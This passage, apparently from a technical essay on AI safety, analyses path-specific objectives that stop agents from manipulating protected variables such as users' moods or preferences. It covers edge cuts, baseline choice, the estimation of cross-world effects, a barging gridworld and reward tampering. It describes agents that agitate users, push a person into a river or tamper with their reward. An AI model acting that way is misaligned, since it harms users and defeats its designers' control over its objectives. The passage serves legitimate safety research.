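The proof of the first claim uses the graphical test for incentives. After the deletions, the only arrow from the previous step into $Z_{t+1}$ comes from $Z_t$, which the agent's action $A_t$ cannot affect because it happens later. The same holds at each later step, where the only arrow from the previous step comes from the previous value of $Z$. No directed path therefore leads from $A_t$ to any later value of the protected variable, so none can lead through one to the reward. By the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the graph admits no control incentive on those values.

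The second claim follows from Pearl's definition, in which the path-specific effect is a total effect in the modified model. In that model, the function for $Z_{t+1}$ receives baseline values along its cut edges, and its one kept parent, $Z_t$, is the same in both runs, so it returns the baseline value of $Z_{t+1}$. $Z_{t+2}$ then takes its baseline value because its kept parent, $Z_{t+1}$, has done so, and the same holds for every later step. The functions for the unprotected state, the rewards and the later actions are unchanged, but they receive these baseline values wherever they refer to $Z$.

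The path-specific effect also subtracts the utility of the baseline run, which is the constant, since it doesn't depend on $a$. In the example, the path-specific effects of the two posts are 0 and $-1$, and the simpler scores are 5 and 4. The calm post scores one click higher on both.

The assumed later actions also depend on the hypothetical world. Suppose $\pi$ shows inflammatory posts to agitated users and calm posts to calm ones. When the agent scores today's inflammatory post, the calculation treats tomorrow's user as calm, so it assumes the agent will show a calm post tomorrow. Today's post gets no credit for preparing the user for further inflammatory posts. Tomorrow the agent will observe the user's real mood, and a new objective will score its next action starting from that mood.

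### Why the cut graph is the one to read

The agent's environment hasn't changed. Inflammatory posts still agitate real users, and agitated users still click more. If we applied the graphical test to the original graph $G$, we would find the path from post through mood to clicks and wrongly infer a possible incentive for this agent.

Everitt and colleagues define incentives in terms of the policies that are optimal in a given model. The agent trained on the path-specific objective is optimal in the modified model, whose graph is $G'$, but not in the original model, where it gives up four clicks by showing the calm post. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use $G'$ to determine its incentives.

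An ordinary agent that shows the inflammatory post gets 9 clicks, but would get 4 if the user's mood were reset to its value under the calm post, so it has a control incentive on mood. In the modified model, the user's mood is the same whichever post the agent picks, so the same kind of reset changes nothing. An agent that shows the calm post there gets 5 clicks with or without the reset.

*MONA* takes the same approach in its theorem about agents rewarded one step at a time. An action still affects later states in the world, but the proof applies the test to a diagram that includes only the rewards the agent is trained to maximise for that action. Both results concern what the agent can gain by influencing something, not whether it has an influence.

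### Which edges to cut

Proposition 1 cuts the edges into the protected variable. The designer's complaint is that mood earns clicks, so another option is to cut the edge from the protected variable to utility. In the two-post example, the posts score 5 and 4 under both cuts, because the function for clicks receives "calm" either way.

The two methods come apart when the protected variable affects an unprotected one. Suppose that the numbers in the table are clicks per visit, that a calm user visits once a day and that an agitated user visits twice. Visits are unprotected, and utility is the number of clicks per day:

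| Edge cut | Calm post | Inflammatory post | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 9 = 18 | Inflammatory |
| Mood to utility | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Inflammatory |
| Post to mood | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Calm |

In the second row, the agent gets no credit for agitated users clicking more often per visit, but it still gets credit for their extra visit. The path from post to mood to visits to utility is intact, so the agent still gains by making people angry. Cutting the edge from post to mood blocks both routes. In the general model, the arrow from $Z_t$ to $S_{t+1}$ creates this kind of route at every step.

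Even without that arrow, cutting only the edges from $Z$ to the rewards could leave a path open through the agent's later decisions. The agent observes $Z_{t+1}$ before choosing $A_{t+1}$, and $A_{t+1}$ affects later unprotected states and rewards. The present action could therefore earn reward by changing the protected variable and, through it, the agent's later actions.

If the designer cut only the arrow from the present action to $Z_{t+1}$, the agent could still influence the protected variable indirectly. It could change the unprotected state, which would then change the protected variable a step later, or it could change what its future self observes, and so change a later action that affects $Z$. Proposition 1 therefore deletes the arrows into $Z$ from both the actions and the unprotected state, at every step from the present onwards. It keeps the arrow from each $Z_t$ to $Z_{t+1}$,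 so the protected variable can still change for reasons unrelated to the present action. It also keeps the arrows from $Z$ to everything else, so the agent still has to allow for the user's mood when predicting which post will do well.

Avin and colleagues prove two rules that show when different sets of cuts give the same effect. The first is that cutting every edge out of a variable is equivalent to cutting every edge into it. In the example with visits, a designer could therefore cut both edges out of mood, the one to utility and the one to visits, and get the scores in the bottom row. The middle row is wrong because only one of them was cut. The second rule is that a designer can restore a cut edge if every path from the action to the outcome through that edge is also cut further upstream.

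Cutting the edges into the protected variable lets the program that computes the score use one baseline value wherever that variable appears. A designer may still want a finer cut if only one of the variable's effects is objectionable, as in the AZT example. The choice of cuts also affects whether anyone can estimate the score, because Avin and colleagues show that experiments cannot determine some path-specific effects, including the one in their antibiotics example.

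## Choosing the baseline

In the last example, the inflammatory post scored badly largely because the calm post was the baseline. A baseline must remove the agent's incentive, which is a matter of following a formal rule. It must also describe a situation in which good actions score well, and no formal rule can guarantee this.

### The independence rule

Farquhar and colleagues require that the value given to the protected variable not depend on the action being scored, "even indirectly". If the value is the same for every action the agent considers, no action can score higher by changing the variable.

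If a designer ignores the rule and uses the mood each post really produces, the scores are the ordinary expected clicks, 5 for the calm post and 9 for the inflammatory one. The agent then goes back to showing the inflammatory post. Farquhar and colleagues note that, more generally, the objective is the standard one from reinforcement learning if the protected variable follows its actual dynamics, including the agent's real influence on it.

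Indirect dependence is easier to miss. Suppose the designer writes a rule that predicts the user's mood from the number of angry replies under a post. The rule doesn't mention which post the agent showed, but inflammatory posts attract more angry replies. It therefore predicts an agitated user after an inflammatory post, and the score returns to 9. To prevent this, the rule may use only facts settled before the present action, or values from a simulation of the baseline.

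### Three ways to supply the value

Farquhar and colleagues describe three baselines that satisfy the rule. Each assigns a value $\bar z$ to the protected variable $n$ steps ahead, starting from the current unprotected state $s_t$ and protected state $z_t$. The last row of the table shows ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Baseline | Value used in the score | What the designer needs to know |
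|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\bar z \sim p^{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | How the whole system would respond to a default policy $\bar\pi$ |
| State | $\bar z \sim \hat p(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | How the variable tends to change by itself |
| Fixed | $\bar z = z_t$ | The variable's present value, and that it changes little |
| None (ordinary) | $\bar z \sim p^{\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | Nothing extra, since the agent's real influence sets the value |

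A policy baseline runs a trusted default policy forward in a simulation. At each step the simulation draws an action from the default policy, works out how the world would respond, and continues from there. After $n$ steps the designer reads off the protected variable. For a single step, the probability of moving from states $s$ and $z$ to states $s'$ and $z'$ is

$$p^{\bar\pi}(s',z'\mid s,z)=\sum_{a}\bar\pi(a\mid s,z)\,p(s',z'\mid s,z,a),$$

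where the sum covers every action the default policy might take. Chaining $n$ of these steps together from $s_t$ and $z_t$, and adding up over all the states the system could pass through and all the final values of the unprotected part, gives the probability of each value of $Z_{t+n}$. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as the most correct of the three baselines. It also demands the most knowledge, because the simulation has to be good enough to show what would have happened under a policy that nobody is running.

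There is a small difference between this and the formal definition of the objective, which uses the default action once and then the policy the agent expects to follow. If the agent expects to show inflammatory posts from tomorrow onwards, a calm post today would only delay the user's agitation by a day, and later moods in the baseline would still reflect the agent's own influence. Using the default policy at every step avoids that. (Some methods deliberately draw the baseline from the agent's own policy, using a separate sample from the action being scored.)

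For a state baseline, the designer writes a rule $\hat p$ for how the protected variable evolves, instead of choosing a default policy. The rule might say, for example, that most angry people calm down overnight. This is easier than simulating the whole system, but the rule may be wrong, and evidence may be hard to find. If someone has used recommenders every day for years, it is hard to tell how their tastes would develop without them. Any default policy implies a rule of this kind once we average over its actions, so a state baseline can be seen as a guess at the rule a policy baseline would have given.

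A fixed baseline holds the variable constant. Farquhar and colleagues use two versions of it. Their formula holds the variable at its present value $z_t$, which the agent reads again at each decision, while their written description suggests holding it at the initial value $Z_0$ throughout. The two versions can lead to quite different behaviour when the variable changes.

They tried all three baselines in their simulated recommender, where users' preferences are the protected variable. For the policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would change under uniformly random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article strengthens slightly at every step. For the fixed baseline, they used the initial preferences. All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, and the policy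 baseline did marginally better than the other two. Preferences in this simulation change slowly, which is when a fixed value should work well, so we can infer little from this result about variables that change quickly, such as mood.

### Harmful defaults that obey the rule

A baseline can satisfy the independence rule and still lead the agent to do what the designer hoped to prevent. Suppose the default in the two-post example is the inflammatory post. The score is now calculated as if the user were agitated, whichever post the agent picks, so the agent gains nothing by agitating anyone. But agitated users click more on inflammatory posts, so the inflammatory post scores 9 and the calm one scores 6, and the agent shows the inflammatory post.

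| Default | Mood used in the score | Calm post | Inflammatory post | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | Calm | 5 | 4 | Calm |
| Either post, at random | Calm or agitated, equally likely | 5.5 | 6.5 | Inflammatory |
| Inflammatory post | Agitated | 6 | 9 | Inflammatory |

The middle row shows that choosing the default at random can still favor the inflammatory post, even though random choice sounds neutral. If the default agitates the user with probability $p$, the calm post scores $5+p$ and the inflammatory post scores $4+5p$, so the inflammatory post scores higher whenever $p$ is above one quarter. This would happen if the default were drawn at random from a catalogue in which a third of the posts are inflammatory.

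Random recommendations are nevertheless a common stand-in for having no recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted to know how people's preferences would change "naturally". Their ideal was a user who could see all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed. No such users exist, so they used a recommender that picks at random, reasoning that this at least removes the system's own choices. They also used people's initial preferences, which they call a very crude baseline.

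A simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gives some idea of how much the choice of baseline matters. They trained a recommender to maximise long-term engagement, then scored the items its users chose by three sets of preferences. The total was 7.49 by the preferences users had developed under the system, −0.08 by their initial preferences, and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. In this case, the score was far lower with either baseline than with the preferences developed under the system, even though random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from the trained system. When the researchers used the two baseline scores in training, they added them to ordinary engagement, whereas a path-specific objective would use one baseline score alone.

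Another natural baseline, "do nothing", isn't always safe or even well defined. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. They are discussing impact penalties, which would reward the agent for keeping outcomes close to those of the crash. With a path-specific objective whose protected variable was the passengers' mood, the agent would instead choose its driving to suit people who had just been in an accident. An expert could design a safer default policy, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

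For a recommender, doing nothing might mean an empty page, a list sorted by date, or no app at all, and users' tastes would develop differently under each. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that an inaction policy is hard to define in practice, though they still find it useful for theoretical analysis. Some platforms have data that could help a designer simulate a default of not recommending. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) uses "holdback" data, which records what people do when the system withholds a recommendation, to estimate whether a user would have streamed something anyway. But the designer would still have to infer users' preferences or moods from what they stream.

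Choosing a default is partly a moral decision. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm by comparing an action with what would have happened otherwise. It takes the default action as an input and offers no general method for choosing it. It also points out that statements about harm often assume a default without saying so, and this applies here too. A platform that says its recommender has no incentive to change users' moods should also have to say which moods it used to score the posts.

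### Frozen values

Freezing the protected variable avoids the need for a default policy, but the frozen value can go out of date. Suppose a recommender decides tonight which post to show a user tomorrow morning. The user is angry about a football match but will have calmed down by then. With tonight's mood frozen, the inflammatory post scores 9 and the calm post 6. Using the mood expected by morning, they would score 4 and 5, so the calm post would rank first.

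Impact penalties have a related problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that an agent penalized for departures from the starting state may interfere with changes it didn't cause, because those changes also reduce its reward. A path-specific agent with a frozen variable has no reason to interfere, since it gets no credit for moving the variable back. It acts as though the change had never happened.

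Using a person's initial preferences as the baseline can hold them to views they have outgrown. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

Reading the value again at each decision keeps it current, but the baseline then includes the agent's past influence. Suppose the recommender shows one inflammatory post by mistake and the user becomes agitated. With that mood frozen, inflammatory posts score 9 and calm posts score 6, so the agent keeps showing inflammatory posts and the user stays agitated. A policy baseline of calm posts would let the system recover, because a calm post would calm this user down and the inflammatory post would then score 4 again. Freezing the user's original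 mood would also work here, but it would ignore any later change of mood unrelated to the system.

Rereading the value also requires the agent to choose each action for that action's score alone. If it maximised today's score plus tomorrow's, it could agitate the user today so that tomorrow's inflammatory post would score 9. Each score would satisfy the independence rule for its own action, but maximising the sum would restore the incentive to agitate the user.

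Even an accurate baseline can mislead if the action changes how someone feels about the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, and an AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet. Without the assistant, he would go on wanting to be one, so an objective that uses those preferences gives the assistant a high score for pushing him into it, even though becoming a poet would end that desire. A baseline like this also gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, which may be the whole purpose of a therapy chatbot.

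### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues built a very small test to show how an agent with a fixed baseline behaves. The agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If it takes the long route, the ice cream melts before it arrives, and it gets a small reward. The short route would give a large reward, but a person is standing on the path beside a river, and the agent can knock them into the water.

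The person's position is the protected variable, with two possible values, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and collects a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues agree that a penalty for barging would work here, but their method is meant for cases without a known penalty. They therefore apply a hypothetical penalty of 11 only afterwards, to judge how well each agent has done. It brings the standard agent's total down to −1.

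The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Under that assumption the short way is never worth taking, even after barging, so the agent takes the long way and gets a payoff of 1. Barging first and then taking the long way would also give 1, because the published payoffs include no penalty for delay. Any small penalty would make taking the long way immediately the better choice.

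Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that takes a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. They report these results:

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Path-specific score | Average reward with barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
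| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The designers wanted the low reward of 1 because the reward leaves out something they care about. The path-specific agent does best on the measure that includes the penalty.

After an accident, the agent deliberately takes the short way, because the person is already in the river and nothing the agent does now can have caused that. From this position, the short way scores 10 and the long way scores 1. Sticking to the long way after an accidental barge would also do worse by the penalised measure, totalling −10 instead of −1. Farquhar and colleagues say that this flexibility is often what we want, although whether an agent should profit from its own accident is a separate question.

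This behaviour depends on using the person's real position at the time of each decision. The designers could instead use the starting position for every step, including the present one, as the recommender test does with initial preferences. The agent would then treat the short way as still blocked after the accident, and would take the long way even though the short way was empty.

The default matters here as much as it did with the two posts. Suppose the designers had chosen barging as the default action, and the agent expected to take the short way whenever it was open. Each action would then be scored as if the person will be in the river at the next step, whatever the agent does now. Barging and walking up to the blocked path to wait would both score 10, while the long way would still score 1. An agent that broke the tie by waiting would find the person still blocking the path at the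 next step, face the same scores and wait again.

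## Estimating the objective from data or a simulator

The barging agent could calculate its scores because its designers had written every payoff in a table. Designers of larger systems have to estimate the score, which depends on an outcome nobody observes. When a recommender shows an inflammatory post and the user becomes agitated, its logs record what the agitated user clicked on, but the score depends on what that user would have clicked on in the mood a calm post would have produced.

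To observe that directly, an experimenter would have to show the user a calm post, record their mood, go back in time, and show them the inflammatory post while holding their mood at the recorded value. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call a quantity like this a "cross-world" counterfactual, because it gives the same action two different values. Estimating it requires assumptions as well as data.

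### One step, and an assumption no experiment can test

Averages over many users are easier to estimate than the response of one user. Take the two posts again, and read the earlier table as clicks per ten views. An inflammatory post then has a 0.4 chance of a click from a calm user and a 0.9 chance from an agitated one, while the calm post has chances of 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose that moods are less predictable than before, so that a fifth of users are agitated even after a calm post. Pearl's "mediation formula" weights the inflammatory post's click rates by the moods that follow the calm post $\bar a$:

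$$\sum_z \mathbb{E}[U\mid a,z]\,P(z\mid \bar a) = 0.4\times 0.8 + 0.9\times 0.2 = 0.50.$$

The calm post scores 0.52, so the agent shows it. Both quantities in the formula come from ordinary data, and nobody has to observe the two worlds together.

The formula assumes that mood and clicks have no hidden common cause, which a designer could check with an experiment that sets both the post and the mood. It also assumes cross-world independence, $U_{a,z} \perp Z_{\bar a}$, which means that how a user would respond to the inflammatory post in a given mood is independent of the mood a calm post would have left them in. The structural models in the earlier sections satisfy this second assumption because their random inputs are independent.

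Robins and colleagues show how the assumption can fail undetectably. In their example, a drug for river blindness sometimes damages the eyes by provoking an immune reaction. Inside a trial, researchers assign the drug at random, and a clinic treats anyone who reacts badly. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug, and there is no clinic. Suppose we want to know how well people would see if they had access to the clinic but took the drug only if they would have bought it outside the trial. The mediation formula gives the wrong answer because some people are more willing than others to accept medical care, which affects both who buys the drug outside the trial and who uses the clinic inside it.

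An analyst who sees only who was in the trial, who took the drug and how well they can see would find no sign of a problem. Willingness has no effect on who gets the drug inside the trial, and outside it has no effect on eyesight except through the drug. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to all four combinations of trial membership and drug would find no confounding. The general reason, given by Shpitser and Pearl (2012) in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, is that an action and the evidence can contradict each other, and no experiment can then produce both. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) therefore treats the link between worlds as the analyst's choice, and keeps it separate from the parts of the model that experiments can test.

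One solution is to find an action that produces the effect in question. Robins and colleagues discuss a study of smoking, high blood pressure and heart attacks. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes have no effect on blood pressure. A nicotine-free cigarette would then produce the cross-world combination in real people, and a trial could compare the result with the formula. A recommender's designer could try something similar by rewriting an inflammatory post in neutral language. This works only if the wording affects clicks solely through mood and the content has no effect on mood, which is unlikely for a news story.

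Estimating the objective is easier when the protected variable is software. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes Raghavan and Bareinboim's technique of "counterfactual randomization", in which an experimenter sends a changed value to some of the mechanisms that depend on a variable and the original value to the others. An engineer can build a program that allows this, but no experimenter can show a person one post and have their mood respond to a different one.

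A designer who doesn't want to assume cross-world independence can still calculate bounds. When mood and click each have two possible values, Robins and colleagues give the tightest ones. The inflammatory post's score must lie between

$$\sum_z \max\{0,\,P(z\mid\bar a)+P(U{=}1\mid a,z)-1\} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_z \min\{P(z\mid\bar a),\,P(U{=}1\mid a,z)\}.$$

With the numbers above, that is between 0.3 and 0.6. The calm post's 0.52 falls inside this range, so the data don't show which post scores higher. If only one user in twenty were agitated after a calm post, the range would shrink to 0.35–0.45 and the calm post would score 0.505, which is higher under any assumption about the link between worlds. This is a reason to prefer a default that nearly always has the same effect on the protected variable.

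### The recanting witness

Objectives that cover several steps face a further obstacle, which remains even if all the random inputs are independent and the designer can run every possible experiment. Avin and colleagues proved exactly when it arises. Let $G$ be the full graph, $G'$ the graph of kept edges, $A$ the action and $U$ the utility. A variable $W$, other than $A$, is a "recanting witness" if

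- a directed path runs from $A$ to $W$ in $G'$,
- a directed path runs from $W$ to $U$ in $G'$, and
- another directed path runs from $W$ to $U$ in $G$ but not in $G'$.

If the graph contains a recanting witness, no set of experiments determines the effect of $A$ on $U$ along $G'$. If it contains none, and the random inputs are independent, experiments do determine it. The name compares $W$ to a witness who changes their story, because $W$ has to take its value under the scored action along one path and its value under the default along the other. (When Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem, a stray "no" reverses its meaning, but they correctly identify $S_1$ as a witness in their own diagram.)

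Two steps are enough to produce one. Suppose today's post affects whether the user starts following a channel, which is the unprotected variable $S_1$. Following the channel leads to clicks tomorrow, which the designer allows. It also affects tomorrow's mood $Z_2$, which the designer protects. The relevant arrows are

$$A_0 \to S_1,\qquad S_1 \to U,\qquad S_1 \to Z_2 \to U,$$

and the objective cuts $S_1 \to Z_2$. To score today's post, we need to know whether the user would follow the channel after this post and also whether the same user would follow it after the default post. Experiments give the proportion of users who follow after each post, but not how the two groups overlap.

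Avin and colleagues prove the theorem with a pair of models that agree on every experiment. Relabelled for the recommender, each model has three equally common types of user:

| Type of user | Model 1, default post | Model 1, other post | Model 2, default post | Model 2, other post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Doesn't follow | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Second | Follows | Doesn't follow | Follows | Doesn't follow |
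| Third | Follows | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |

In both models, two thirds of users follow the channel after the default post and one third after the other post. Suppose that following the channel makes users excited the next day and not following leaves them bored. Users who follow or are excited always click, and everyone else clicks half the time. The default post scores 5/6 in both models. In Model 1, every user follows after exactly one of the two posts, so in the world used to score the other post, each user either follows the channel or is excited, and the score is 1. In Model 2, the third type of user neither follows nor is excited in that world, so the score is 5/6. Even after running every possible experiment, a designer couldn't tell whether the other post scores higher than the default or the same.

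A single-step objective avoids the problem because its only cut edge starts at the action. Some objectives with longer paths avoid it too. In the AIDS example, pneumonia is a witness because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. But headaches affect survival only through the painkillers patients take for them, so the same question about painkillers can be answered.

When an agent acts repeatedly, there will usually be a witness. Even if $S_1$ had no direct effect on later moods, the agent's next action would usually be one, because it depends on $S_1$ and affects both the unprotected state, along a kept edge, and the protected variable, along a cut edge.

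Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception. If a post changes $S_1$ by the same amount for everyone, we can subtract that amount to get each user's value under the default. People are unlikely to respond to posts that uniformly.

### Simulators and substitutes

In a simulator, the designer can observe both worlds by running the same user twice with the same random inputs and recording whether they follow the channel after each post. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the independence assumptions can be built into a simulated environment. The calculation can also take little compute, and in their simulated recommender all three baselines added less than 15% to the training time.

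A simulator gives the right answer for simulated users, though, and someone has to decide how those users behave. If engineers fit the simulator to data, Models 1 and 2 would pass every test equally well but give different scores. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated robot tasks, where a fair comparison of two actions requires the same hidden friction and the same chance variations in contact in both runs. Two models can fit every visible movement equally well but imply different hidden disturbances, and therefore different outcomes for the action not taken.

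Another approach is to change the question to one we can answer from data. Díaz proposed replacing one of the witness's two values with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the values of similar people. We then need only the proportion of users who would follow the channel after each post. Farquhar and colleagues' baselines similarly draw the protected variable from a distribution instead of working out each user's value. The draw doesn't depend on the action being scored, so this still satisfies the independence rule.

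But it can change which action scores highest. In the example above, suppose we draw tomorrow's mood from the moods the default post produces across users in general. The default post now scores 17/18 and the other post 16/18, so the agent shows the default. If we had used each user's own mood, the other post would have scored higher than the default in Model 1 and the same in Model 2.

In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such disagreements occur by simulating 320 settings in which a cause could help some people and harm others along the same path. Depending on the type of data, the twin effect and the original effect had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of settings. With the wrong sign, an agent would prefer the default to a better action, or a worse action to the default. Disagreement depended strongly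 on the correlation between the witness's two values, which a designer can't learn from experiments. The two effects are equal when the outcome is linear and the witness and the mediator don't interact. For outcomes with two values, Le and colleagues derive limits on the gap between the effects, and a designer can estimate these limits from data.

Statisticians have also extended these methods to cases with hidden causes. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses proxy variables (measured stand-ins for hidden common causes) to estimate the effect through one mediator while the witness keeps a single value. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) deals with unrecorded witnesses. These methods are useful for a narrower objective, but the cuts in Proposition 1 require the witness to take two values at once.

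### When two variables always move together

Farquhar and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, because the model that produces it contains no path from the action to the protected variable. But they also cite Armstrong and Gorman, who pointed out in 2021 that an agent whose model lacks this path may still choose the manipulative action, because the model attributes the protected variable's effect to another variable.

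Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy items. If a beginner loses to an expert who carries an expensive weapon, the beginner may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy one. To stop the system profiting from this mistake, the designer protects $R$, the player's ranking of the items, by scoring each match by the purchase the player would make with their original ranking $r_0$. A match also changes $K$, the player's knowledge of how to play, which the designer leaves unprotected, so the score must be based on what the player would buy with the new $K$ and the original ranking.

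In both versions of the example, a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive weapon are equally good, and the player starts out knowing this. In one version the flashy weapon is a sword, and in the other it is a mace:

| Flashy weapon | Opponent carries | Knowledge $K$ after the match | Ranking $R$ after the match | Player buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Longsword | Swords are useful | Equal | Longsword |
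| Sword | Flashy sword | Swords are useful | Flashy sword is better | Flashy sword |
| Mace | Longsword | How to use a sword | Equal | Longsword |
| Mace | Flashy mace | How to use a mace | Mace is better | Mace |

The method works in the sword version. To score a match against the flashy sword, the system must estimate what a player would buy if they had learned that swords are useful but still thought the two swords were equal. Players who faced the longsword have those beliefs, and they buy the longsword. The system therefore predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent it picks, so it gains nothing by misleading the player.

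In the mace version, the system needs an estimate of what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but still ranking the weapons equally. The data include no such player, because everyone who learns about the mace also comes to overrate it. Two models fit the observed purchases equally well: one has purchases depending on the ranking and correctly predicts a longsword, while the other has them depending on knowledge and predicts a mace. A system that uses the second model will keep matching beginners with mace-carrying experts. Removing the incentive to change the ranking was never meant to rule out side effects, but here the system acts just as it would if it were trying to change the ranking.

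Real data would usually contain a few exceptions, and Armstrong and Gorman concede that a system with enough data and a good enough model could learn the right answer. But they worry that the exceptions may be unrepresentative. For example, the only player who faces the mace and keeps their original ranking might be an artist who never notices how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then use that artist's preferences to choose opponents for every player.

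One reply is that the trouble comes from the diagram, which has no direct arrow from the match to the purchase and so assumes that a match can affect spending only through knowledge and rankings. But an opponent might also steal the player's possessions, and the player would have to buy replacements. The diagram also lacks an arrow between knowledge and rankings, which leaves their connection implicit. With both arrows added, the designer can protect rankings as before, and knowledge as well if the two are hard to separate. Each further variable the designer protects makes the system worse at earning money, and if the aim were to earn less, picking opponents at random would be simpler.

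The redrawn diagram is more realistic, but it doesn't help with the estimate because it adds no data, and both models of the mace purchases still fit. The direct arrow makes the problem worse by allowing a third model, in which facing the mace leads to the purchase whatever the player knows or believes. It also undermines the sword version, which used players who faced the longsword to stand in for players who faced the flashy sword. That substitution is valid only if the opponent has no other effect on what people buy.

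Protecting knowledge does more to answer the objection. If the original diagram is right, the system would then score every match by what players buy with the knowledge and rankings that a longsword match produces. It has plenty of data on that, so the mace loses its advantage. However, the system would also get no credit for teaching people to play, even though the designer had no objection to such teaching. And if the direct arrow belongs in the diagram, protecting knowledge doesn't remove the problem raised by the third model.

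With a correct model, the objective gives the right answer in both versions, so the argument doesn't show that the objective is wrong. The example also has no recanting witness, so experiments that set knowledge and rankings separately would determine the score. But Armstrong and Gorman's system has data only from the matches it has arranged, and in those matches knowledge and rankings always vary together.

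### What a designer can check

The designer could detect the mace problem by counting, for each action and each value of the unprotected variables, how often the protected variable takes its baseline value in the data. For players who faced the mace and kept their original ranking, the count is zero. A count of three or four should worry the designer nearly as much, since those players may all be artists. Statisticians call the requirement that such cases can occur "overlap". *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) states a version of it: among people with the same background, any value of the mediator that can occur under one action must also be possible under the other.

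Where overlap is poor, the designer can fit several models that predict the observed purchases equally well and compare the scores they give. If one predicts a longsword and another a mace, the data don't determine which is right, and the agent shouldn't act as though they did. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine the answer, because models of similar design may share the same mistake. To check cross-world assumptions in a simulator in the same way, the designer can vary how strongly a user's responses to the two posts are correlated, keep the proportions from experiments fixed, and see whether the best action changes.

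Neither check supplies the missing data, so someone has to vary the protected variable independently of everything else. The game's designers could give some players a tutorial that teaches them to use the mace and also tells them, truthfully, that it is no better than the longsword. If the tutorial works, those players will know how to use the mace but still rank the weapons as they did before, and their purchases will show which model is right. This wouldn't reveal how one user's responses in two worlds are related, so it helps with the mace but not with a recanting witness. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives a method for choosing the experiments that would narrow the bounds most, and it treats cross-world quantities as assumptions because no trial can measure them.

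Experiments on protected variables can also be hard to justify. To learn how angry users behave, a platform might have to make some users angry on purpose, which is what the designer set out to prevent. The tutorial is easier to defend because it moves players' beliefs back towards the baseline and the truth. In 2020, Carey and colleagues suggested learning what people click on from users who have each seen only one post, before the system has had much chance to change their opinions, though a platform would then have to throw away most of its data.

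## Training methods that cut a path

Estimation is easier when the designer already has the baseline value. The designer can use a copy of the current reward program in place of the future one, or a saved model of a user's tastes in place of the tastes the user later develops. Researchers built several training methods on substitutes like these, mostly without calling them path-specific objectives. Farquhar and colleagues later classified the older methods by the baseline each implies. MONA, the 2025 method of rewarding each step on its own, leaves later rewards out of the score.

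### Optimising with the current reward function

An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the program that computes the reward, or with the feedback that trains that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a gridworld, a simulated grid of cells, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks over the user's cell, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip the numbers itself by stepping on the cells that hold them, and an ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

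In 2007 Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should judge future states by the reward function it has now. If $\theta_k$ stands for the reward function at time $k$, the agent choosing at that time maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\theta_k) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\theta_t).$$

This is a fixed baseline. Later versions of the reward function no longer appear in the score, so flipping a number doesn't make any future state worth more.

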